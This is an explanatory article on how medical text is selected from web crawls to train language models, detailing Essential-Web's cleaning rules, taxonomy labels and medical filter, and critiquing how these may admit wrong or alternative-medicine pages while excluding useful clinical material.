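# Selecting medical text from web crawls to train language models, and the safety risks of text that looks clinical

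## Medical text, web crawls and language model training

A medical language model is a language model with extra training on text about health and disease, so that it can answer clinical questions, summarise records or draft advice. Much of that text now comes from the open web. Developers use software to pick out pages that seem to be about medicine from a general web archive, then train the model on those pages. People with medical training read at most a small sample of them.

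Medical pages from web crawls are attractive for training language models because they are plentiful, cost little to collect, and cover questions that journals rarely discuss in plain words. But a page can look clinical and still be wrong, and a model trained on it may repeat the error to someone who acts on it.

### How a model learns from text

Language models process text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a huge collection of text and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, write the quantity to minimise in its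 standard form:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ, given the tokens before it. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens in its training text. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. It treats a page with a wrong dose the same way as a page with the right one, and the model learns to give a higher probability to whichever wording is more common in that kind of passage.

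Pretraining a language model can take trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen particular skills. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on 7.1 trillion tokens.

Most builders of medical models avoid that expense. They take a model that someone else has pretrained and continue its next-token training on medical text, which is called continued pretraining. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) describes the aim, for a set of Italian models, as absorbing the field's terminology, syntax and patterns of reasoning. The amount of text varies widely. The corpus for *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), an early open medical model, held 48.1 billion tokens. About 1% of them were general text, which builders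 mix in to stop a model from losing what it learned before. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a ByteDance report on a model that handles both text and images, gives the size of its continued pretraining corpus as about 640 billion tokens.

Annealing is a final stretch of pretraining on selected text. During this stage the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, falls to zero. Developers tend to save their best text for annealing, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports dropping the lower grades of web text from it entirely. Developers can also use annealing to compare datasets, since finishing one half-trained model several times takes far less compute than training several models from the beginning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a test in which Meta's researchers annealed a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters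 on 40 billion tokens, with 30% of the weight on the dataset under test and 70% on the usual mixture.

An annealing comparison run at a single length can mislead. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, annealed a 7-billion-parameter model in runs of 2 to 75 billion tokens, with a tenth of the text drawn from the source under test. They defined a source's value as the model's error on a set of questions after a run without that source, minus its error after a run with it. On medical questions, web text rephrased by a language model did better in the short runs, but plain web text selected by a quality filter did better in the longer ones. They trained only one model per setting for each of these sources, so the crossing point is uncertain, but the reversal is a good reason to check how long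 any annealing comparison ran. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a release of 24 trillion tokens of labelled web text from the company Essential AI, reports an annealing comparison of its medical corpora at one length, 80 billion tokens.

### Common Crawl

Most open collections of web text derive from Common Crawl, a free archive that a nonprofit of the same name has gathered since 2008. The nonprofit publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Common Crawl puts the whole archive at more than 300 billion pages. It also cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

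The archive's crawler decides which addresses to visit partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links. This favours well-connected sites, which can include shops selling supplements. Stored files also do not change once written. If a hospital corrects a page about drug interactions in March, the February crawl still holds the old version, and a dataset built from many crawls may include both.

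### Why medical builders turn to the web

The usual argument for taking medical text from web crawls begins with the limited size of sources such as PubMed, the US government's free index of biomedical literature. In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) put PubMed at about 10 billion tokens and say that training a large model from scratch typically requires hundreds of billions to trillions. Their own corpus, drawn from a general web collection, has about 25 billion.

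The 10 billion figure is loose because it depends on what one counts. In the *MEDITRON-70B* corpus, nearly 16 million abstracts make up 5.5 billion tokens, but full-text papers from PubMed and its open archive, PubMed Central, account for roughly 42 billion. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors what to do, come to only 107 million tokens, even though the builders gathered them from 16 recognised sources. A company that can pay for licences can get more text. ByteDance obtained 280 billion tokens from licensed medical books and papers, according to *MedXIAOHE*, and still added 310 billion tokens from the public web. So the shortage is mainly of vetted text that anyone may use, and it is most severe for text about treating patients.

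The style of vetted medical text is at least as good a reason to turn to the web as its limited size, because continued pretraining can manage with a few billion tokens. PubMed holds journal publications, many of them on molecular, biochemical or genomic research, as Felipe and colleagues point out. Rahman and colleagues argue that its abstract-style prose underrepresents the explanatory, question-and-answer writing that a medical assistant has to produce. A model trained only on abstracts has few examples of how to answer a parent who asks whether a feverish toddler needs a doctor tonight.

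Patient records would supply the missing clinical language, but privacy law and hospital policy keep nearly all of them closed. Researchers who do gain access usually get records from one institution. The Italian builders had 126 million words of text from a single hospital's emergency department, including discharge letters, nursing notes and triage assessments. Other sources are also smaller in languages other than English. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, used web text for a French medical model because existing French corpora were small and came from a handful of sites.

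Human annotation is expensive, and Ostapenko and colleagues consider it mostly unfeasible for pretraining data. A doctor who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 625 years to get through 25 billion tokens once, even without stopping to look anything up.

Software selects the pages, using methods that have developed in three stages. The earliest large web corpora, such as Google's C4 in 2019, used hand-written rules to remove duplicates and pages with statistical signs of junk. From 2024, builders added a single quality score from a classifier trained to recognise text similar to a chosen set of good examples. The newest approach gives each page several labels, such as subject, document type and difficulty, so a builder can select medical reference articles and exclude medical advertisements. Common Crawl now distributes such labels for its archive, with medicine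 as one of the categories.

### The medical tests

Builders judge the resulting models largely by examination questions. Five tests recur in this field.

| Test | What it contains | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, many of them short patient histories | 25% (four options) |
| MedMCQA | Questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India | 25% |
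| PubMedQA | Research questions with a paper's abstract, to answer with yes, no or maybe | 33% |
| CareQA | Questions from Spain's exams for specialist training in the health professions, also available in English | 25% |
| MMLU, medical part | Six subjects from a broad multiple-choice collection: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine | 25% |

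PubMedQA mostly measures reading, because the abstract usually contains the answer. The other tests depend on what the model has retained from training. Large models score close to the maximum on some of these tests. *MedXIAOHE* reports 97.9% on MedQA-USMLE, against 96.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. But the small models that researchers use to compare training corpora often score within a few points of guessing on the harder tests. All five tests give the model the permitted answers to choose from, so none of them shows what it would write if a patient asked how much of a drug to take.

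### Subject, form and correctness

Clinical-looking text has the vocabulary and form of medical writing, whether or not its content is correct. An invented example is "Adults with mild pneumonia should take amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for five days." If 500 were changed to 5,000, the sentence would still be about medicine, read like a guideline and be grammatical, but the dose would be ten times too high.

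Unvetted text is text that no qualified person has checked before it goes into training, such as a page about gout that a marketing agency wrote for a clinic and no doctor read. The page may still be entirely accurate.

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or unsupported. For example, if someone asks whether two drugs interact, the output might cite a trial of 412 patients that found no problem, when no such trial took place. Bad training text can cause such an answer, but a model trained only on sound papers can also produce one.

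Huang and colleagues found that medical web text includes scientific papers and clinical guidelines alongside wellness blogs and commercial health pages. They note that a scientific review and a promotional post about the same supplement can carry the same subject label. More labels help to separate those two documents, but are much less help with the pair of amoxicillin sentences, which differ by one digit. Felipe and colleagues scored every document in their corpus for relevance, factual precision and safety, yet warn that the corpus may still contain misinformation and outdated content.

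Some evidence suggests that models also learn the form of medical text sooner than its content. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued training eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text and tested each at 18 points during training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and judged the quality of free-text answers by having another language model compare each adapted model's replies with the original's. The preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Ratings for clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelled off early, while ratings for factuality kept rising until the end of training.

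The comparison of speeds covers only six models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so Doll and colleagues treat it as a tendency. It is still a concern for medicine, because for part of its training a model may sound more like a doctor than its knowledge warrants, and readers without medical training have little besides the sound to judge it by.

Filters select pages by subject and form because software can recognise these across billions of pages with little computation. Safety, however, depends on whether the content is correct. The central questions are how far filtering by subject and form can replace checking for correctness, and what answers patients and doctors get from a model where it can't.

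## How crawled pages are cleaned and labelled

In June 2025, Essential AI released Essential-Web v1.0, a dataset of English web pages from Common Crawl, each labelled in the same twelve categories. The company has also published its cleaning rules, label definitions and labelling model, so outsiders can work out in some detail how it processes a medical page.

Suppose a hospital publishes a 1,500-word page about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. Common Crawl collects the page in 2016, 2018 and 2021. In 2019 the hospital changes its advice about one of the drugs for endometriosis.

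### Removing copies

Essential-Web starts with 248.4 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots, dated from 2013 to September 2024. Cleaning removes nine out of ten of these documents, about four-fifths of them because they are duplicates.

| Stage | Share removed at this stage | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | – | 248.4 billion |
| Exact duplicates within a snapshot | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
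| Exact duplicates across all snapshots | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Near-duplicates within a snapshot | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |
| Pages not in English | 50.8% | 34.8 billion |
| Pages that fail the quality rules | 32.1% | 23.6 billion |

Some of these stages ran at the same time, so *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* estimates the share for each one from a subset of documents.

The software finds exact duplicates by computing a hash for each document, a number that depends on every character of the text, and keeps one document per hash. The 2016 and 2018 copies of the endometriosis page are identical, so it removes one of them. It keeps the 2021 copy, which has a different hash because the hospital rewrote a sentence.

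Near-duplicates need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of short word sequences in two documents, so J is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no sequence in common. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. The company used a standard shortcut, MinHash, which reduces each document to a list of small fingerprints, here 14 bands of nine. Any one fingerprint matches between two documents with a probability of J, and the software treats the documents as near-duplicates if all nine match in at least one band. The chance of that is

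P = 1 − (1 − J⁹)¹⁴

which comes to 44% at J = 0.7 (the company's target), 87% at 0.8 and 99.9% at 0.9.

Two copies of a long drug leaflet that differ by one digit in a dose have a J close to 1. If two clinics post them in the same month, almost certainly only one copy remains, and the method does not favour the correct one. But the company ran this stage on each snapshot separately, so the old and new versions of the endometriosis page, which come from crawls years apart, both stay in the dataset.

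### The quality rules and medicine

The language filter removes half of the remaining text and makes the dataset useless to anyone who wants medical text in French or German. The next stage applies rules with thresholds that the company's researchers tuned by hand.

The software applies one group of rules to every page. It rejects pages with fewer than 50 words, pages where the most common two-word phrase takes up more than 20% of the characters, and pages where repeated passages make up more than about half of the text. Most medical articles pass, but the software may reject a short emergency instruction or a list of drug interactions that repeats the same warning under every drug.

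A second group rejects a page if any of these is true:

- more than 95% of its words are different from one another
- more than 60% of its words contain no letters
- it has more than ten words from an obscenity list
- a language classifier scores it below 0.6 for English.

Pages skip this second group of rules if a classifier scores them above 0.3 for mathematics or programming. The company wanted to keep as much of those two subjects as possible, and rules of this kind treat formulas and code as junk. Medicine has no such exception, so a mostly numerical page of normal blood test ranges is removed unless it scores as mathematics.

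The obscenity rule is the most worrying of these for medicine. It uses Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company compiled to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock admits that the choice is subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This test is reasonable for a picture library but has little to do with whether a page is fit for training a medical model.

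The rule will remove more sexual-health and gynaecology pages if the version of the list that Essential AI used contains the ordinary names of body parts. Shutterstock invites additions to the list, so versions may differ. If "vagina" and "rectum" are on it, the endometriosis page could easily exceed the limit, because it needs both words to describe where the disease occurs and where it hurts. If the list is mostly slang, the page should stay within the limit. The limit is also not adjusted for page length, so a thorough article is more likely to exceed it than a brief one.

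The dataset can't be used to count the medical pages the rule removed, because the company labelled pages by subject only after cleaning. However, *Essential-Web*, Essential AI's public description of the dataset, shows that each surviving page is stored with its count of listed words. A builder could look for indirect evidence of removals by checking whether many gynaecology pages have counts of nine or ten, just under the limit.

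*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* contains no pages crawled after its last snapshot, in September 2024. Amazon's registry of open data lists the dataset as "Not updated", so any guideline that changed after that date appears only in its old form. Each page includes its crawl date, which a builder can use to drop older copies. The crawl date is a poor guide to the age of the advice, though, because a page crawled in 2024 may have last been edited in 2009.

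### The twelve labels

| Group | Labels | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three levels of subject code | Broad field, field within it, branch of that field |
| Form | Document type, version 1 (17 values) and version 2 (25 values) | The kind of page |
| Content quality | Reasoning depth, education level, technical correctness | How far the text reasons, whom it suits, how accurate it appears |
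| Educational objectives | Knowledge domain, cognitive process | The kind of knowledge and mental work in the text, on a scale from educational theory |
| Extraction | Extraction artifacts, missing content | Damage from the crawl or from the conversion to plain text |

In each category, a page can have a main label and, if it fits two descriptions, a second one. The main labels alone occur in 14.1 million different combinations.

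The subject code comes from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain scheme that John Mark Ockerbloom published in 2010 to be compatible with the Dewey system used in libraries. Each digit narrows the subject: 6 stands for technology and the practical arts, 61 for medicine, and a third digit for a branch of medicine. In Dewey, 615 covers drugs and treatments, 616 covers diseases, and 618 covers gynaecology, obstetrics, and the care of children and old people. The endometriosis page should get 618, perhaps with 616 as its second label. Because the scheme follows library tradition, medicine is under 6 with engineering and agriculture, while biology is under 5 with the natural sciences. Selecting science pages by the first digit alone would therefore include biology but miss most of medicine.

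The two document-type schemes overlap. Essential AI devised version 1, which has labels such as "Academic/Research", "Reference/Encyclopedic/Educational" and "Promotional/Advertisement". Version 2 copies the formats of an earlier project, WebOrganizer, and adds a label for pages that fit none of them. It makes some finer distinctions, such as between a knowledge article, a tutorial and a "listicle" like "ten foods that fight inflammation".

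Reasoning depth runs from "No Reasoning", for a page that only states facts, to "Exceptional Reasoning", for novel theory, long chains of argument or proofs. A drug's entry in a formulary, the reference book doctors use for doses, might well be labelled "No Reasoning" because it gives doses without reasons.

The technical correctness label has five grades, from "Technically Flawed" to "Exceptionally Correct", plus a separate value for pages with no technical content. The definitions mix accuracy with presentation. A "Highly Correct" page has precise definitions, clear explanations and a strong command of technical material. The grade above it mentions formal proofs and precise calculations, which suits mathematics better than medicine. A language model picks the grade from the page's text without checking other sources. The label therefore records how accurate the page appears to a model,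 which is a weak basis for judging whether its advice is safe for patients.

### WebOrganizer

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by 24 topics and 24 formats. They drafted the categories from existing web directories, used Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) to label sample pages, and revised the categories that the model could not reliably distinguish. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums. The formats in Essential-Web's version 2 therefore depend partly on what a language model can recognise from text.

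Under the labelling scheme, a knowledge article must be written in an objective and neutral style and published on a moderated platform, such as Wikipedia, or by a reputable source. A model can judge style directly, but it has to guess at moderation and reputation from the wording and perhaps the web address. The notes to the scheme give the example of an organisation's "About" page, which may look like a knowledge article but "is not verified and may contain self-promotion". A supplement company's description of its product in the tone of an encyclopaedia is hard to classify for the same reason.

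Health, which includes wellness, nutrition and veterinary science as well as medicine, made up 6.5% of the corpus. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, knowledge articles 3.6% and academic writing 2.7%. If topic and format were independent, knowledge articles about health would make up about 0.2% of the corpus.

They nearly are independent, according to Wettig and colleagues, who measured the overlap with normalised mutual information:

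NMI(X, Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

H(X) is the entropy of a label, which is high when pages are spread evenly over many values. I(X; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the topic gives no clue to the format and 1 if each label determines the other. For topic and format it was about 0.10. Individual pairs can still be strongly associated, as documentation and software development were. The researchers also had an algorithm group similar pages into 24 clusters without predefined categories. These clusters matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13), so sorting pages by similarity alone would do little to separate articles from advertisements.

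The team then tested whether the categories help in training. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics or formats, and used the results to fit a statistical model that predicted which mixtures would do best on two general tests. They then trained models with about a billion parameters on the selected mixtures. Average accuracy over nine tests was 51.6% with the unsorted corpus, 53.7% with the selected topic mixture, 53.4% with the selected format mixture and 54.6% with both. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that scores pages for educational value, gave 54.2% alone and 56.2% when combined with the mixtures.

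None of the nine tests is specifically medical. The mixture predicted to work best for the whole of MMLU more than doubled the share of health pages, to 14.0%, while the one for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, cut it to 5.1%. A page's value for training therefore depends a good deal on which test the builder has in mind. Wettig and colleagues also say that their categories do not capture factual errors, and that scores for individual documents might do better.

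### A large model and its small copy

Essential AI used the same method as WebOrganizer to label pages with less computation. A large model, the teacher, labels a sample of pages, and a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It labelled 104.6 million pages in two rounds, because the researchers added more categories after the first. The student has half a billion parameters and started from the smallest model in the same family.

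The student labels 70 pages a second on one processor, 50 times as many as its teacher, which labels 1.4. Its smaller size accounts for only part of this, since it was just 3.6 times faster when it used the teacher's instructions and answer format. The teacher wrote 791 tokens about an average page, and when the researchers cut this to a list of codes about 51 tokens long, the student's speed rose another tenfold. They gained the last factor of 1.4 by training the student to work without written instructions, which had taken up about 2,100 tokens. However, the student gives only a number for each label, with no explanation of why it rated a page "Highly Correct", for example.

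Labelling all 23.6 billion pages took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 GPUs. It would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours at the teacher model's speed. The company expects other builders to benefit too, because anyone can now select pages by their stored labels without training a new classifier.

Neither model processes the whole of a long page. If a page has more than 30,000 characters (around 5,000 words), the software passes on 10,000 from the beginning, 10,000 from a random place in the middle and 10,000 from the end. A clinical guideline of 300,000 characters is therefore labelled from a tenth of its text. This hardly matters for the subject code, because a guideline on asthma is about asthma throughout, but it matters more for technical correctness, because a wrong dose may be in the text the models didn't process.

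### How far the labellers agree

The usual statistic for comparing two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of pages on which two labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For example, suppose two labellers sort 100 pages into medical and other. Each calls 10 pages medical, and they agree on 94 pages, 7 medical and 87 other. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of pages, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. Kappa is well below 0.94 because most of the agreement is on pages that are obviously not medical. Of the 13 pages that at least one labeller called medical, they agreed on only 7.

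Essential AI changed the formula slightly to allow for second labels. Two labellers count as fully agreeing if they share any label, so "medicine, then psychology" matches "psychology, then social science". The estimate of chance agreement accounts for this. The researchers also devised a stricter version that gives partial credit for partial overlap. It reduced some odd swings in the results, but they did not publish its scores because the choice of version affected none of their decisions.

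The reference labellers were two commercial models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each kappa below is the average agreement with these two models, measured on 2,017 random pages and on a set of 871 pages with extra science and technology.

| Label | Teacher, random | Student, random | Teacher, science | Student, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject code, level 1 (such as 6) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
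| Subject code, level 2 (such as 61) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Subject code, level 3 (such as 618) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Document type, version 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Document type, version 2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

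The student model labels subject and form about as well as its teacher. Agreement at the second level of subject codes, which includes code 61 (medicine), is high enough for sorting pages in bulk. Agreement is lower at the third level, so a builder who wanted only gynaecology would get a less accurate selection than one who wanted all of medicine. These figures cover all subjects together. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives no kappa for medical pages alone, and the science set has only 232 pages under all of code 6, which includes engineering.

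Technical correctness was the teacher's weakest label on both sets. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that agreed with the references better overall, but it scored only 0.60 on this label on the random pages. The student scored 0.72, closer to the references than the teacher, even though it learned from the teacher's labels. Training on many examples may have averaged out some of the teacher's inconsistency, or the student may label more uniformly. On the science pages, raw agreement with the references rose from 77% for the teacher to 94% for the student, but agreement expected by chance also rose, from 55% to 78%. Chance agreement rises when a labeller uses the most common grades more or gives two labels more often. Kappa corrects for this and still improved. However, it measures agreement with two other language models, which could make the same mistake about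 a drug.

The low score for extraction artifacts needs a similar correction, because kappa magnifies a drop in agreement when nearly all pages are clean. On the random pages, the student's raw agreement was 79%, down from 93% for the teacher. That drop still matters for medicine because this label is meant to catch tables scrambled in the conversion to plain text, and a dosing table with misaligned columns can pair a drug with another drug's dose.

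Essential AI tested whether language models are suitable as references by having six people label 1,150 pages between them. Average kappa between two people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, while kappa between a person and a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3) ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. All six people agreed more with the models than with each other. The company takes this as a justification for using models, which is fair for subject and form. But the six people labelled only subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level. No person checked the labels for technical correctness, the category where a doctor's opinion would have been most useful.

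The researchers also checked that the labels do not repeat one another. Average normalised mutual information between categories was 0.079 for the teacher and 0.092 for the student on random pages, close to the figure for WebOrganizer's topics and formats. The average excludes overlapping categories, such as the second document-type scheme. A document type therefore adds information that the subject code lacks, so filters that combine them can work.

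### How many of the right pages the labels find

Agreement between labellers does not tell a builder how much good text a filter misses. For that the company measured recall:

recall = wanted pages that the filter finds / all wanted pages

The researchers hand-picked websites that are at least 90% about one subject, and used every page from those sites in a large sample of the cleaned crawl as the set of wanted pages. They picked 42 sites for mathematics, such as the question forum MathOverflow, and 30 for programming. A filter that keeps everything has perfect recall, so they also reported how much of the sample each filter kept.

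Filtering 102.6 million fresh pages by the student's code for mathematics kept 0.52% of them and found 97.6% of the wanted pages. A simple word-based classifier for mathematics had to keep almost half of an earlier sample to find 98.5%. Filtering the fresh pages by the codes for computing kept 7.6% and found 97.1% of the wanted pages. Also requiring certain document types reduced the share kept to 4.9% and recall to 95.8%.

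These results are excellent, but pages on a specialist site are probably easier to recognise than stray pages on other sites. The sample also came from text that had already passed the cleaning, so a page that the obscenity rule rejected would not count as a miss.

The company measured recall only for mathematics and code, so the share of good medical pages that code 61 misses is unknown. It could have measured recall for medicine in the same way, for instance with a national health service's pages on diseases and treatments. Some good medical pages surely end up under other codes. When the researchers labelled FineMath 3+, an existing collection of mathematical web pages, only 61.9% of its documents had mathematics as a main or second subject, and many of the others were under physics or economics. Medical text probably scatters similarly, with articles on depression under psychology and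 articles on vaccination policy under the social sciences.

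## How subject codes and document types are combined into a medical filter

Essential AI built its medical dataset with a taxonomy filter, a rule that keeps or rejects a page by its stored labels. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* prints the rule as Algorithm 6. A page has to meet four conditions:

1. One of its two subject codes begins with 61, for medicine, and the other begins with 50, 51, 54, 57, 58, 59 or 61.
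2. At least one of its two main document types is on a list of allowed types, and neither is on a list of barred types.
3. Its main label for reasoning depth is "Basic Reasoning" or higher.
4. Its main label for technical correctness is "Highly Correct" or "Exceptionally Correct".

Essential AI promotes this kind of filtering as a way to make datasets of several billion tokens in minutes. Of the 23.6 billion pages in Essential-Web, 235 million (1.0%) pass the medical rule.

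### The pair of subject codes

The stored codes often have several decimal places, as in 616.075, but the rule uses only the first two digits. Medicine (61) can be paired with science in general (50), mathematics (51), chemistry (54), biology (57), plants (58), animals (59) or medicine itself, and either code can be the main one.

The pairing is probably meant to exclude pages where medicine is only the setting, such as a report on a lawsuit against a hospital or a biography of a surgeon. Such a page should get one code for medicine and another for law or biography, and so fail the filter. The paper does not justify the pairing, but it gives the aim of the dataset as "scientific medical documents", and a comment above the list of permitted codes calls them "hard-science".

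A separate comment inside the rule describes the pair as medicine with "another science code", but two medical codes also satisfy the rule because 61 is on the list. In all eleven records displayed in *eai taxonomy med w dclm 100b sample*, a published extract from the finished dataset, both codes are medical. In eight, both come from the same branch of medicine, for example 616.075 and 616.079. Eleven records are too few to generalise from, and they are not a random sample. If they are typical, the rule mostly finds pages with two medical codes and only occasionally pages that connect medicine with chemistry or biology.

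Requiring a pair of subject codes also excludes medical pages that have only one, since the second code is optional. Suppose the labelling model gives one article on asthma only the code 616.2, and gives a similar article both 616.2 and 615. The rule rejects the first article, although it is no less medical than the second. Essential AI has not published the number of medical pages with a single code, so this loss could be small or very large. A filter can use these labels without requiring a second code, as the same paper's "Top Math" filter does by requiring only that the main code be 51.

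Pages with two codes fail if the second is outside the permitted list. In the Dewey scheme, these combinations would be affected:

- medicine and psychology (15), such as a page on how people cope with a cancer diagnosis
- medicine and ethics (17), such as an article on consent to surgery when a patient has dementia
- medicine and law (34), such as a guide to the confidentiality of health records
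- medicine and social services (36), which is also where Dewey puts addiction and suicide as social problems
- medicine and physics (53), such as a page on radiation doses in cancer treatment
- medicine and engineering (62), such as a page on insulin pumps.

The exclusion of physics is odd in a list of hard sciences. The first four exclusions matter more for safety, because those subjects cover much of what a careful doctor considers besides the disease. The filtered text will tend to have more about how the body breaks down an antidepressant than about what to do when someone taking one talks of suicide. Some pages on suicide will still pass, because the labelling model may give them two psychiatric codes. Builders also usually add medical text after a model has trained on general web pages. The filter therefore shifts the training text away from these subjects without removing them.

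### Where self-care and alternative medicine fall

The dataset's own names for four branches of medicine are "Health and Hygiene" (613), "Materia medica, Drugs, and Pharmacy" (615), "Pathology and Diseases" (616) and "Surgery and Dentistry" (617). The names in the other rows below follow Dewey.

| Code | Branch |
|---|---|
| 610 | Medicine in general, including nursing and the medical professions |
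| 611 | Anatomy |
| 612 | Physiology |
| 613 | Personal health, including diet and exercise |
| 614 | Public health and forensic medicine |
| 615 | Drugs and other treatments |
| 616 | Diseases |
| 617 | Surgery and dentistry |
| 618 | Gynaecology, obstetrics, and the care of children and old people |

Most self-care falls under Dewey class 613. Alternative therapies have long fallen under 615, next to prescription drugs. An old edition of the Dewey tables, *Tables (Volume 1)*, puts mind cures, faith cures, water cures, herb doctors and patent medicines under 615.8. Modern Dewey also puts homeopathy and chiropractic in 615.

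This is sensible in a library, which has to shelve books on faith healing whether or not faith healing works. *Free Decimal Correspondence* (Ockerbloom, 2009) describes an early version of the scheme as a basis for shelving or subject browsing in a simple library collection. It causes a problem when used to filter training text, because a page that recommends herbs and a special diet for diabetes can get 615.5 for treatment and 613.2 for diet, and this pair satisfies the rule just as two codes for heart disease would. Three of the eleven sample records combine 613.2 with a code beginning 615.5.

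A builder could exclude 615.5 and 615.8, but that would also remove good pages, since Dewey puts physiotherapy and radiotherapy under 615.8 too. The labelling model also assigns these detailed codes less reliably than it identifies medicine as a whole. So the filter has to rely mainly on document type to separate a pharmacology article from an advertisement for a herbal remedy.

### Allowed and barred document types

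Each page has a main document type in both of Essential AI's schemes, and the rule checks the two together.

| | Version 1 (17 values) | Version 2 (25 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Academic/Research; Reference/Encyclopedic/Educational | Academic Writing; Documentation; Knowledge Article; Q&A Forum |
| Barred | Advertising and online shops; forums and other social pages; news and opinion; blogs and other personal pages; software; pornography; machine-generated text; pictures, video and sound | Tutorials; structured data; news from newspapers or organisations; product pages, user reviews and spam; personal blogs and comment sections; "about" pages for people or organisations; listicles and content listings; legal notices; creative writing; transcripts; truncated pages |
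| On neither list | Search/Directory/Bibliography; Legal/Regulatory; Government/Political; Literary/Creative; Reviews/Criticism; Unclassified | FAQ; Nonfiction Writing; Customer Support; Unclassified |

A page with one type that is on neither list passes if its type in the other scheme is allowed. For example, a health ministry's page on measles could have the types "Government/Political" and "Knowledge Article", and it would pass because of the second. Of the 425 possible combinations of the two types, 40 pass.

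Using two schemes makes it harder for an advertisement to get through, because one "Product Page" or "Promotional/Advertisement" label is enough to reject it. The filter accepts "Q&A Forum" under version 2 but rejects "Social/Forum" under version 1, and the paper's examples of "Social/Forum" include Q&A boards. Most Q&A threads will therefore be rejected, though an "ask the doctor" column might pass if it is labelled as reference material under version 1.

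Barring two of these types removes some of the most practical medical text. "Tutorial" covers step-by-step guides, so instructions for using an inhaler or giving first aid for choking are likely to fail. "Structured Data" covers datasheets and glossaries, and may well include tables of doses or normal blood test results. It is hard to see why a medical filter should reject these but allow essays, which can pass because "Nonfiction Writing" is on neither list. The filters for mathematics and programming both allow tutorials or structured data, but they also allow personal blogs and comment sections, which would be a much worse idea in medicine.

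The rule checks only the main document types, so a page passes if the labelling model gives it "Reference/Encyclopedic/Educational" as its main type and "Promotional/Advertisement" as its second. Checking the second labels against the barred lists too would take two more lines of code.

### Reasoning and correctness

The reasoning condition is easy to meet. The paper defines "Basic Reasoning" as basic analysis with minimal explanation. A page that explains why a drug causes drowsiness should qualify. A drug's formulary entry can fail both as structured data and for lack of reasoning, even if all its numbers are right.

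The correctness condition is stricter and rejects pages labelled "Mostly Correct", a grade for text with minor flaws, omissions or incomplete explanations. A leaflet for parents leaves a lot out on purpose, so it could get that grade without containing an error. It also fails if the labelling model classifies it as having no technical content. Journal articles have the precise definitions and technical vocabulary described in the higher grades, so this condition probably tilts the dataset further towards research.

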